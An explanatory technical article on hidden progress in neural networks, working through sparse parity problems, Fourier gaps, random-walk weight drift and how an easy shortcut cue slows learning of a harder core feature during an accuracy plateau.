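# Hidden progress on hard features while a shortcut keeps accuracy flat

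## What does it mean for a network to learn something its accuracy does not show?

Hidden progress is a change inside a neural network that brings it closer to solving its task while its accuracy or loss stays the same. Researchers have studied it mostly on small artificial problems, where they know exactly what the network has to find. It matters particularly for shortcut learning, where the training data contain an easy pattern that usually gives the right answer and a harder one that always does. The network learns the easy pattern and its accuracy stops rising, perhaps for a long time. The accuracy curve doesn't show whether the network is making progress on the hard pattern during that time.

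### Loss, accuracy and gradient descent

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. On a task with two possible answers, +1 and −1, the network turns each input $x$ into a real number $h(x)$. The sign of $h(x)$ is the network's answer, and the absolute value is its confidence. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the sign matches the correct label $y$.

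Training minimizes a loss, a penalty that varies smoothly with the network's output. It does not use accuracy directly because a tiny change to the weights usually flips no output's sign, so accuracy stays the same and doesn't show how to adjust the weights. A common loss is the logistic loss, $-\log \phi(y\,h(x))$, where $\phi(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns the output into a probability. The product $y\,h(x)$, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right. A network that outputs 0 everywhere gives each answer a probability of one half, so its loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

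Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights $\theta$ a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The version in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) also shrinks all weights slightly at every step, which is called weight decay.

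### An easy cue and a hard core feature

Suppose someone trains a network to recognise handwritten digits, and most sevens in the training images are red. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes how a network learns the digit's colour rapidly at the start of training, while the digit category becomes dominant only later. The shape is the core feature, the function of the input that determines the label on every example. The colour is a cue, an easier function that agrees with the label on most training examples but not all. The share on which it agrees is the agreement rate $q$. Examples where cue and label agree form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group.

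Images make poor laboratory material, since nobody can say precisely how much harder a shape is than a colour. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, therefore built a version out of bits. Each input is a string of values that are either +1 or −1. The core feature is the product of ten particular bits, and this product is the label. The cue is the product of four other bits. The remaining bits are noise. To produce an example, the generator picks, with probability $q$, a random string on which the two products agree, and otherwise one on which they disagree. In their main parity experiments $q$ is 0.9. The network, with a single hidden layer of 100 units, gets fresh examples at every step and so cannot memorise a fixed training set. (They write λ for $q$; some other work on the same problem uses λ for $1-q$.)

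A parity is a product of chosen bits, and it is sparse when only a few of many bits are chosen. Parities are awkward to learn because flipping any one of the ten core bits flips the label, so knowing only some of them does not help predict the label. Barak and colleagues state that, for uniformly random strings, the product over a guessed set of bits has zero correlation with the label unless the guess is exactly right. A learner that has nine of the ten bits therefore gets the same feedback as one that has none.

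With the cue at $q = 0.9$, the four-bit product has a correlation of $2q - 1 = 0.8$ with the label. The ten-bit product still has a correlation of 1, and every other subset still has a correlation of zero. The network therefore has two products to find, and the four-bit one is far easier. With 50 input bits, there are 230,300 subsets of size four and about 10.3 billion of size ten. These counts give a rough idea of the difference in difficulty, although gradient descent does not try subsets one by one.

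### What a network scores when it uses only the cue

A network that has learned only the cue is right whenever cue and label agree, so its accuracy is 90%. It scores 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the same values for a purely cue-based predictor in a smaller version of the problem. The network's balanced accuracy, the mean of the two group scores, is 50%, the same as random guessing. Qiu and colleagues instead report the correlation between prediction and core feature, which ranges from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 50%.

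The loss takes a line more. Let the network output $m$ times the cue, with $m$ positive. Its average loss is

$$-q \log \phi(m) - (1-q)\log \phi(-m)$$

and this is smallest when $\phi(m) = q$, which gives $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. At $q = 0.9$ that is $\log 9 \approx 2.197$: the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the answer that the cue suggests. Each majority example then costs 0.105 nats and each minority example 2.303, and the weighted average is 0.325 nats. Both Qiu and colleagues and LaBonte and Muthukumar put a factor of 2 in front of the logarithm when they define the loss, so in their units the same network would read 0.650.

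The curves flatten at these values. Accuracy rises from about 50% to about 90%, and the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.325. The shortcut plateau is the flat stretch that follows, during which the network predicts from the cue alone. A network that uses only the four cue bits cannot do better, but the core feature would give perfect accuracy and a loss close to zero. A clean plateau is not guaranteed. Qiu and colleagues also tried functions whose parts a network can learn one after another, and with these the two features developed at the same time.

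### Reading a feature off a function

For functions of ±1 inputs, the standard way to measure how much of the core feature a network contains is the Fourier coefficient. The coefficient of a function $f$ at a set $S$ of bits is the average of $f(x)\prod_{i \in S} x_i$ over all input strings $x$, weighted equally.

Two bits are enough to see it work. Let $f$ be the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so that it equals −1 only when both bits are −1. For the empty set the product is 1 by convention, and the coefficient is just the average of $f$, which *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) works out as 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. For the set that holds both bits, the four values of $f \cdot x_1 x_2$ are +1, −1, −1 and −1, whose average is −1/2. The coefficients of the single bits are both +1/2. Together they rebuild the function:

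$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2$$

A parity has a coefficient of 1 on its own set of bits and 0 on every other set. The cue-only network's answers therefore have a coefficient of 1 on the set of four cue bits and 0 on the set of ten core bits. The coefficient on the core bits is the core correlation that Qiu and colleagues plot.

However, the result depends on which function one analyses: the network's answers, its real-valued output, or the gradient that drives its training. The core feature can be present in one and absent from another, which is how the network can make progress without improving its ordinary scores.

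### Changes that flip no prediction

If the core feature begins to contribute to the output, $h(x)$ becomes 2.197 times the cue plus $g$ times the core feature, with $g$ growing from zero. The two terms have the same sign on majority examples but opposite signs on minority examples, so the network gets minority examples wrong until $g$ exceeds 2.197.

| Strength $g$ of the core feature | Probability of the correct answer, minority example | Overall accuracy | Loss (nats) |
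|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 90% | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 90% | 0.093 |
| 2.5 | 0.58 | 100% | 0.063 |

By the third row the loss has fallen by more than two thirds, but neither accuracy nor balanced accuracy has changed. The output has a Fourier coefficient of 2 at the core bits, while the answers still have a coefficient of 0. The arithmetic is idealised, since it holds the cue's contribution fixed and has the core feature add the same amount on every input, but the effect is general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that if a score depends only on whether an underlying quantity has passed a threshold, the score jumps even when the quantity rises smoothly.

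Some of the sudden leaps reported in language models may be of this sort. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the dispute and conclude that the choice of metric accounts for some reported leaps but not all, because sharp changes also occur in continuous quantities. In the running example, this is the mild form of hidden progress, and anyone who plots the loss next to the accuracy will see it.

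### Structure that does not reach the output

A network can also keep learning while its loss is flat. This is harder to see, and *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) notes that a flat loss is usually taken to mean that learning has stalled. The network's output is a weighted sum over its hidden units, and those units can change a good deal while the sum hardly changes. For example, a unit's weights may shift towards the ten core bits while its contribution to the sum is still tiny, or while other units cancel it.

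*Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026) shows hidden progress on a problem without any cue. The target depends on only a few directions in the input space, and Kumar measures how well the directions the network is sensitive to align with them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over fifty random starts on one such target, the average alignment rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 updates, while the loss stayed near one, roughly the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Kumar also fitted a new last layer to the hidden units at different moments, without feeding it back into training, and the refitted network's error fell from 0.829 to 0.455 over the same period. The hidden units had become much more useful, but the network's own output did not yet show it. However, the training used exact gradients, averaged over all possible inputs, which are not available in practice, and computing the alignment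 score requires knowing the right directions in advance.

Most of the evidence on sparse parities concerns this form. Barak and colleagues found long stretches in which the weights moved steadily in an informative way but neither error nor loss visibly improved. They attribute this movement to the Fourier gap, a difference in size between the coefficients that drive the gradient on relevant inputs and those that drive it on irrelevant inputs.

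Qiu and colleagues also refit the last layer, in networks that have a cue to rely on. They retrain only that layer, on data with equally large majority and minority groups, and then measure how well the result matches the core feature, which gives the decoded core correlation. If this correlation rises during the shortcut plateau, the hidden units carry information about the core feature that the network's answers do not reflect. The original output may still have depended on the core feature, because a contribution too weak to outweigh the cue, as in the table above, would also raise the decoded correlation. One has to look at the loss to tell whether the output included such a contribution.

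### Averages that cover a small group

The third way is that overall accuracy gives little weight to a small minority group. It equals $q$ times the majority accuracy plus $1-q$ times the minority accuracy. Suppose a network keeps its perfect majority accuracy and improves from 0% to 50% on the minority. At $q = 0.9$, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. At $q = 0.99$, it rises only from 99% to 99.5%, which is easy to mistake for noise. Balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 75% in both cases.

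The average loss is less prone to this than one might expect. In the cue-only network at $q = 0.9$, the minority makes up a tenth of the examples but about 71% of the loss, because the network assigns high probability to the wrong label on every one of them.

LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that models that rely on a cue can be accurate on average and still do no better than random guessing where the cue is missing or reversed. They avoid this problem by reporting majority and minority accuracy separately. Language models have a similar problem, but with thousands of small groups instead of one. Barez and colleagues describe how these models learn to use earlier parts of a long text. The total loss curve shows a small bump when this happens, while a score that compares the loss on the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) with the loss on the 50th changes abruptly during the same period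 of training.

Splitting the score by group fixes only this last problem. Balanced accuracy stays at 50% throughout the shortcut plateau, whether or not the hidden units are changing.

### What the evidence has to establish

The best-known case of late improvement is grokking, in which a network performs well on new examples only long after it has fitted its training set. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. They trained a small network on division modulo 97, and it reached almost perfect accuracy on the training examples within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million to reach the same level on held-out examples.

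The term "progress measure" became established in work on sparse parity and on grokking. It refers to a number computed from the network's internal state that changes gradually while accuracy or loss is flat. Researchers differ on what such a measure must do. Barez and colleagues want a quantity that varies continuously as a mechanism forms inside the network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, require measures that "precede and are causally linked to the phase transition", meaning the sudden change in behaviour. Barak and colleagues require the number to predict the time to successful convergence.

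A measure can meet one of these demands and fail the others. The hidden units might increasingly encode the ten core bits, but in a form the finished network never uses. Or the growth might be necessary but look the same in runs that escape the plateau early and runs that escape late, so it would not help forecast the escape. A measure can also forecast the escape without helping to cause it, if it merely rises alongside the actual cause.

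Researchers need to find out three things about the core feature during a shortcut plateau: whether it grows at all, whether its growth causes the later change in the network's answers, and whether they can predict when that change will come by measuring the feature beforehand. The third has been tested least. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations so far are retrospective. Researchers analyze the finished network to work out what to measure, then apply that measure to copies saved earlier in training.

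## How can a hard feature grow when the loss is flat?

The mechanism is easiest to follow when the data contain no cue and the label is just the product of $k$ relevant bits out of $n$. A network that has not found those bits is right half the time. Barak and colleagues trained networks on this problem with fresh random examples at every step. In almost all their set-ups, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%.

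The experiments covered fifteen kinds of network, from two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units down to a single neuron with a sine-wave output. The problems had up to 30 input bits, at most four of them relevant, and batch sizes ranged from one example to 1,024. For every combination, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs.

### Random search or steady growth

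A long flat stretch that ends in sudden success has two obvious explanations. Gradient descent might search at random, with the noise in each batch pushing the weights until they happen to reach a solution. Or the weights might move towards the solution the whole time, by amounts too small to change the network's answers. Barak and colleagues first compared these explanations without looking inside the network.

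A search that guesses subsets at random has the same chance of success at every guess, so it is more likely to finish on the first guess than on any other. With 30 inputs and three relevant bits there are 4,060 subsets, so about 246 out of a million such searches would succeed on the first guess. The researchers ran a million training runs, and none succeeded near the start. Some runs took far longer than the median, but none finished much faster.

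This could just mean that the weights need time to move far enough for a blind search to succeed. The effect of initialisation, the random weights a network starts with, is harder to reconcile with blind search. When the researchers trained repeatedly from the same starting weights but with different random examples, the loss curves looked alike and the runs finished at similar times. Most of the variation came from the starting weights, whereas a blind search would soon lose any trace of them.

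On small problems, the finishing times grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional to $k$. A blind search over weights would take time exponential in $n$, because a random network has almost no chance of resembling a sparse parity. A search over subsets of size $k$ would take about $n^k$ guesses, which is much closer to the observed times, so this scaling alone does not rule it out. However, nothing in a standard network restricts the search to subsets of size $k$. The observed times also grew faster than the power law for large $n$, which would not happen in a subset search.

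Varying the network's width also tests whether training is a random search. Random search speeds up in proportion to the number of searchers, so if each hidden unit were a searcher, a network with a thousand times as many units should finish about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues varied the width from one unit to three million, with 1,000 runs per setting, and found no such speed-up. Extra width mainly made very slow runs rarer.

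The researchers could also rule out that the networks imitate Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations. That method finds a parity quickly from perfect labels but fails when some labels are wrong. The networks still learned a three-bit parity among 50 inputs when they flipped 49% of the labels at random.

### What one neuron's gradient contains

The case for steady growth rests on a calculation. Take a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Set all its weights to 1. To keep the algebra short, use the correlation loss, which is minus the label times the output. If one weight $w_i$ changes slightly, the output changes by $x_i$ when the neuron is active and by nothing when it is inactive. The population gradient, which is the gradient averaged over all possible inputs, is therefore

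$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[\textstyle\sum_j x_j > 0\big]\Big]$$

where the last factor is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise.

If $x_i$ is one of the relevant bits, multiplying the label $y$ by $x_i$ removes that bit from the product, because $x_i^2 = 1$, and leaves $k-1$ bits. If $x_i$ is irrelevant, it joins the product, which then has $k+1$ bits. So each entry of the gradient is, up to sign, a Fourier coefficient of the neuron's on-off function. The order of the coefficient, which is the number of bits in the product, is $k-1$ for a relevant input and $k+1$ for an irrelevant one.

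The on-off function's coefficients are half those of the majority function, which is +1 when most bits are +1 and −1 otherwise. Ignoring signs, majority's coefficient of order $k-1$ is $(n-k)/(k-1)$ times as large as its coefficient of order $k+1$, so relevant and irrelevant inputs receive different gradients.

With $n = 5$, $k = 2$ and the label $y = x_1x_2$, one can check this by counting. The neuron is active on the 16 of the 32 possible inputs that have at least three +1s. For the relevant weight $w_1$, the product $y\,x_1$ reduces to $x_2$, while for the irrelevant weight $w_3$, the product $y\,x_3$ is $x_1x_2x_3$.

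| Inputs on which the neuron is active | Number of inputs | Sum of $x_2$ | Sum of $x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five +1s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four +1s | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Three +1s | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | −2 |

Dividing the totals by 32 gives 0.1875 and −0.0625, which are half the majority coefficients of 0.375 and −0.125. The gradient is the negative of these values, so a step raises each relevant weight by 0.1875 times the learning rate and lowers each irrelevant weight by 0.0625 times the learning rate.

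With a learning rate of 0.1, the relevant weights reach about 1.32 after 17 steps and the irrelevant ones fall to about 0.89. The neuron is still active on the same 16 inputs, and its accuracy is still exactly 50%. The correlation loss improves from −0.19 to −0.33, because the signal is large with only five input bits. With 51 input bits, four of them relevant, the gradient entries are about 0.0011 and 0.00007 in size, and the neuron's initial correlation loss is also only about 0.0011 in size. Changes on that scale would go unnoticed in an ordinary loss curve.

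This neuron cannot solve the problem by itself, because its output can only rise as its weighted sum rises. The product of two bits is +1 when both are −1, falls to −1 when they differ, and returns to +1 when both are +1, so a network needs several neurons to compute it.

Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can grow a hard feature while the loss is flat, using two-stage training. The first stage is a single step on a very large batch, with weight decay strong enough to erase the starting weights, so the hidden layer is left with essentially the gradient. In neurons with suitable starting signs, every relevant input has a weight near $1/(2k)$, and the irrelevant inputs have weights close to zero. The hidden layer now distinguishes the relevant inputs, but the network still outputs zero for every input. The second stage trains only the last layer, which combines $k$ neurons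 with different thresholds into the zigzag. Suitable signs are rare when $k$ is large, so the proof needs about $k\,2^k$ hidden units, up to a logarithmic factor, and this number does not grow with $n$.

They also show that the hidden layer has to change. A network of this size with a frozen hidden layer cannot represent every sparse parity, whatever the weights in its last layer.

### The Fourier gap and its cost in examples

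The calculation works because of the Fourier gap. Formally, a function $f$ has a gap of $\gamma$ at the set $S$ of relevant bits if

$$|\hat f(S^-)| \ge |\hat f(S^+)| + \gamma$$

for every set $S^-$ that leaves out one bit of $S$ and every set $S^+$ that adds one bit to $S$. Here $\hat f$ stands for the Fourier coefficient. In the five-input example, majority has a gap of 0.25 and the neuron's on-off function has a gap of 0.125. For fixed $k$, the majority gap shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ as the number of inputs grows.

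Real training uses a finite batch, so it only estimates the population gradient. If every entry of the estimate is within $\gamma/2$ of its true value, the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values are the relevant ones. The error of an average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, so reaching this accuracy takes about $\log n/\gamma^2$ examples, or roughly $n^{k-1}$. The factor $1/\gamma^2$ is 64 in the five-input case and about 870,000 with 51 inputs and four relevant bits.

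A few dozen perfectly labelled examples would be enough to identify the right subset, because each one rules out about half of the wrong subsets and there are only 249,900 subsets of size four among 51 inputs. Gradient descent needs more because it works with noisy averages over examples. In the statistical query model, which describes learners that receive only such averages, a learner that makes $T$ queries with error tolerance $\tau$ must satisfy $T/\tau^2 \ge c\,n^k$ for some constant $c$. Each average contains very little information about the answer, which makes the problem hard and steady growth slow.

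Functions with easier parts need fewer examples to learn. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, a 2024 paper on tree-based methods, summarises a result for very wide two-layer networks and functions with the merged-staircase property. Such functions build up their terms one new variable at a time, as in $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. The network can learn typical functions of this kind from a number of examples proportional to $n$. A parity has only the last term, so the network cannot start by learning a simpler one.

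The gap also explains why the network needs a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum, when $k$ is odd. For an odd number of inputs, all even-order coefficients of majority are zero, so without a bias to break the symmetry, the neuron above has a zero gradient on every weight. Label noise shrinks every gradient entry by the same factor. With 49% of labels flipped, a fiftieth of the signal remains, and training needs about 2,500 times as many examples.

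### A random walk with a drift

With small batches, no single step reveals the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues describe what happens instead as a biased random walk. If the gradient stays roughly the same as at initialisation, then after $t$ steps a weight has moved by about

$$\beta_i t \pm \sigma\sqrt{t}$$

where $\beta_i$ is its average movement per step and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in one step. The noise partly cancels from step to step, but the drift keeps adding up. The Fourier gap means that relevant weights have a larger drift than irrelevant ones.

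In the example with 51 inputs and four relevant bits, the drift of a relevant weight matches the noise after about 12,000 steps at a batch size of 32. After 120,000 steps, the drift would be about three times as large as the noise. This rough estimate assumes that the gradient never changes, but it shows how thousands of updates that each look like noise can add up to real movement. In the actual runs, the loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones.

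The progress measure that follows from this picture is the largest movement of any single weight since initialisation:

$$\rho_t = \max_i\,|w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|$$

For a hidden layer, the maximum runs over all its weights. As a control, the researchers trained on labels that were pure noise. The weights still moved, but only as far as random walks without drift would. On real parities, $\rho_t$ was clearly larger, even while loss and accuracy were flat.

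Anyone can compute this number without knowing which bits are relevant, but it doesn't identify the feature that is growing, which matters once a cue is present. The researchers make only a modest claim for it, because a program that tried all subsets in a fixed order would also have a progress measure, the number of subsets it had tried. The existence of such a measure therefore rules out only a search without memory. The stronger evidence for the Fourier gap comes from the gradients and from watching the relevant weights grow.

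The measure does not work everywhere either. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies the same idea to a deeper network on a task that also involves a parity. The weight movement levelled off early in training and gave no warning of the later improvement. A Fourier measure of the parity in the fourth hidden layer gave little early warning either, since it stayed near zero until about the time the network began to generalise.

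### Why the plateau takes up most of the training time

The random walk describes slow growth but not a sudden end to the plateau. To follow a complete training run, Barak and colleagues designed a simplified network called the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the inputs into $k$ blocks of $n' = n/k$ bits, takes a weighted sum within each block and multiplies the $k$ sums. Each block contains exactly one relevant bit.

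Let $v_i$ be the weight on the relevant bit in block $i$. With the correlation loss and exact gradients, the irrelevant weights never move, and the relevant ones follow

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \prod_{j \ne i} v_j$$

so each relevant weight grows at a speed equal to the product of the others. If they all start at 1, they stay equal and the equation becomes $dv/dt = v^{k-1}$. For $k = 3$ the solution is $v = 1/(1-t)$. The weight takes until $t = 0.5$ to double, reaches 10 at $t = 0.9$ and 100 at $t = 0.99$, and goes to infinity at $t = 1$.

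Accuracy responds late because the relevant weight has to compete with the noise in its block. The other $n'-1$ weights still have size 1, and their contributions add up to a random number of typical size $\sqrt{n'}$. If the relevant bit outweighs this noise on a share $p$ of the inputs, independently in each block, the network's accuracy is about

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,p^k$$

because one block with the wrong sign is enough to spoil the product. Suppose there are three blocks of 1,000 inputs. An accuracy of 51% requires $p^3 = 0.02$, so $p$ is about 0.27 and the relevant weights must reach about 11. By then, about 91% of the time to perfect accuracy has passed. With four blocks of the same size the figure is about 99.6%.

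The theorem generalises this. For $k \ge 3$, the share of the time to perfect accuracy that the network spends at 49% error or worse is at least

$$1 - O\big((n')^{1-k/2}\big)$$

which approaches 1 as the blocks get larger. Multiplication contributes to the plateau twice: it makes the weights grow slowly at first and explosively later, and it keeps accuracy near 50% until every block is fairly reliable. The full version for random starting weights assumes that the product of the relevant ones is positive, which happens half the time.

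The theorem is about the error, although its title refers to a loss plateau. The correlation loss in this network equals $-v^k$ and falls from the beginning. With three blocks of 1,000 inputs, it goes from −1 to about −1,300 by the time accuracy reaches 51%. But the individual outputs vary by about 30,000, so an average over an ordinary batch would hardly show the change. Barak and colleagues prove a separate result for training on random batches of any size, including single examples. With a suitable learning-rate schedule and the same condition on the starting weights, the disjoint-PolyNet learns the parity in about $(n')^{2k-1}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

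### Where the proofs fall short of the experiments

The proof for ordinary two-layer networks covers fewer cases than the experiments. It requires starting weights of +1 or −1, so that each neuron computes a majority, whose coefficients have exact formulas. In practice, people draw the weights from a uniform or Gaussian distribution, so each neuron computes a weighted majority. Barak and colleagues calculated the gaps for such neurons by brute force with 15 inputs. These gaps were often comparable to the majority gap, but no proof covered them.

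*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) has since shown that this matters for large parities. With Gaussian weights, the relevant coefficients are on average exponentially small in the number of bits in the parity, whereas plain majority's coefficient on the set of all $n$ bits shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The paper concludes that gradient descent with slightly perturbed gradients fails on any particular large parity. This doesn't contradict the successful runs, most of which had only a few relevant bits, but it limits how far the mechanism extends.

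The proof also requires batches of order $n^k$, up to logarithmic factors, so that the relevant bits stand out after one step. The experiments worked even with one example per batch. Small batches are harder to analyse because the weights move before training has covered enough data, so each new gradient is computed at a different point. The researchers suspect that this movement explains why training slowed down more than expected on large problems. The movement can also help, as the Fourier gap of a sine neuron grew during training, which their theory does not explain.

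Later work reduced the number of examples but kept the batches large. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), Kou and colleagues proved in 2024 that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry learns a $k$-bit parity in about $\log n$ steps. Each step needs about $n^{k-1}$ examples. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) notes that this matches the statistical query lower bound, and that for $k = 2$ another proof shows that about $n$ examples and a network of logarithmic width are enough.

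Adding layers can give a network a gradient signal that a layer trained alone lacks. If hidden units square their weighted sums, a single layer's gradient is zero on every parity of more than two bits. But Barak and colleagues trained three-layer networks of this kind on parities of up to four bits, and all ten runs in each setting succeeded within 20,000 steps. The later layers multiply more bits into the first layer's gradient.

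Some networks have no plateau, so progress is not always hidden. When Barak and colleagues used large batches and 1,000 hidden units that raise their weighted sums to the power $k$, the error fell steadily from the start. ReLU networks had plateaus at every batch size. The researchers leave open why the activation function makes such a difference.

### What theory since 2025 has added

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) is the most direct extension, and studies the trade-off between the size of the hidden layer and the precision of the gradient. In its construction, each neuron reads a pool of $s$ inputs instead of all $n$. Smaller pools give a stronger signal, proportional to $s^{-(k-1)/2}$. But a relevant bit produces this signal only in a pool that contains all the other relevant bits, so the network needs about $(n/s)^{k-1}\log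 n$ neurons to cover every possibility. For $k = 3$, making the pools a fifth of the size makes the signal about five times as strong. The network then needs about 1/25 as many examples but about 25 times as many neurons.

They also prove a lower bound that nearly matches this construction. The width of the hidden layer times the number of examples must be at least about $n^{k-1}$, up to logarithmic factors. Below that, noise can cancel the signal completely. Different parities then produce the same all-zero feedback, and a learner that changes its hidden layer only in response to feedback never changes it.

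Singh and colleagues define width as the number of different functions in the hidden layer, ignoring differences that come only from the signs of the weights. If all weights are +1 or −1 and there are no biases, a million neurons count as one. This may partly explain why three million hidden units brought no proportional speed-up, although those runs used standard random weights, which are more varied than signs. The theory concerns an idealised learner with bounded noise, and its construction finds the relevant bits in a single round, so it predicts when the signal is detectable but not how long a plateau lasts in ordinary training.

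*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) modifies the gradient of the hidden layer to shorten the plateau. The experiments used batches of 32 and problems with two relevant bits among 400 inputs, three among 100, and four among 50. The modified method typically solved them after a few epochs, while ordinary gradient descent went through a long plateau. This fits the idea that the gradient contains the information early on and ordinary training is slow to use it, but it doesn't test the Fourier gap directly.

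*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* cites two proofs of hidden progress for a problem other than parity: teacher-student regression, where one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. One proof covers training on the exact population loss, and the other covers a modified update rule that orthogonalises the gradient.

The parity results above also depend on the inputs being uniformly random. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) considers bits that lean towards +1 or −1 by random amounts. Each relevant bit then usually correlates with the label on its own. Suppose the label is the parity of three bits and each is +1 with probability 0.75, so its average is 0.5. The covariance between the label and one of these bits is $0.5^2 - 0.5^3 \times 0.5 = 0.1875$, however many irrelevant inputs there are, while for an irrelevant bit it is zero.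 Using this signal, a two-layer network trained one layer at a time can learn any function of a fixed number of bits from batches of about $n^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent stays at 2 even for a parity of many more bits.

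## What does an easy cue do to the growth of the hard feature?

An easy cue slows the growth of the core feature once the network has learned the cue, because examples that the network already gets right contribute little to the gradient. How much gradient is left depends mainly on how often the cue is wrong. At the start of training, the cue does not weaken the gradient that favours the core feature.

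### The cue's head start

Qiu and colleagues extend the one-neuron gradient calculation to data with a cue. Let $\xi_k$ be the majority function's Fourier coefficient of order $k$, and let the cue have $s$ bits and the core feature $c$ bits. For neurons with suitable starting signs, the Fourier gap between relevant and irrelevant inputs is, up to sign,

$$\left(q-\tfrac12\right)(\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}) \quad\text{for cue bits},\qquad \tfrac12\,(\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}) \quad\text{for core bits.}$$

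The expression for the core bits does not contain $q$ and is the same as it would be without a cue, so at this point the two features do not interfere. The cue has a much larger gap. With 51 inputs, a four-bit cue, a ten-bit core feature and $q = 0.9$, the gap is about 0.00098 for the cue and 0.0000016 for the core feature, a ratio of about 600. The ratio depends heavily on the number of inputs. With 21 inputs, close to the 20 that Qiu and colleagues used in some of their parity experiments, it is only about 16.

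They then adapt the two-stage proof for sparse parities to show that the network learns the cue when the core feature has many more bits than the cue. At best, such a network reaches the best solution that uses only the cue, which has a margin of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$.

### What is left of the core feature's gradient

With the logistic loss, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong answer. Call this probability the example's error. If the network outputs $m$ times the cue, the error is $1-\phi(m)$ on a majority example and $\phi(m)$ on a minority example. Weighted by the size of each group, the errors are

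$$A = q\,(1-\phi(m)), \qquad B = (1-q)\,\phi(m).$$

Some hidden units do not yet contribute to the output. The core feature is right in both groups, so both push these units towards it, with total strength $A+B$. The cue is right on the majority but wrong on the minority, so the groups push in opposite directions, and the net push towards the cue is $A-B$. For 100 examples at $q = 0.9$, the numbers are as follows.

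| Cue margin $m$ | Majority error | Minority error | Sum (push towards core) | Difference (push towards cue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 24.2 | 7.3 | 31.5 | 16.9 |
| 2.197 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |

At the cue-only optimum both groups contribute $q(1-q)$. The push towards the core feature is therefore $2q(1-q)$, compared with $\tfrac12$ for a network that outputs zero. The ratio is

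$$4q(1-q),$$

which is the slowdown factor that Qiu and colleagues prove. At $q = 0.9$ it is 18/50, or 0.36. Half of the remaining signal comes from the ten minority examples, which the network gets badly wrong. The other half comes from the ninety majority examples, on which it is right but still only 90% confident.

The proof also shows that the cue terms cancel at the optimum, leaving a scaled-down version of the gradient that balanced data would produce. The learned cue therefore slows the other hidden units without pushing them in a wrong direction.

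| Agreement rate $q$ | Cue margin at the optimum | Core gradient relative to no cue | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.04 times |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 25 times |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.004 | 250 times |

A rough estimate, which assumes that the cue stays at its optimum, gives the same slowdown with small batches as in the table. The cue lowers the average squared error from $\tfrac14$ to $q(1-q)$, so the noise is multiplied by the square root of $4q(1-q)$, while the core signal is multiplied by $4q(1-q)$. In the random-walk picture, the number of steps before the drift matches the noise then grows by a factor of $1/(4q(1-q))$. Label noise that weakened the signal equally would slow learning more, because it doesn't shrink the noise as a cue does. It raises the number of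 examples needed by the square of the factor by which it weakens the signal.

In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the time networks took to learn the core feature similarly changed little until $q$ reached about 0.8 and then rose steeply. Even at $q = 0.99$, networks trained on fresh examples eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

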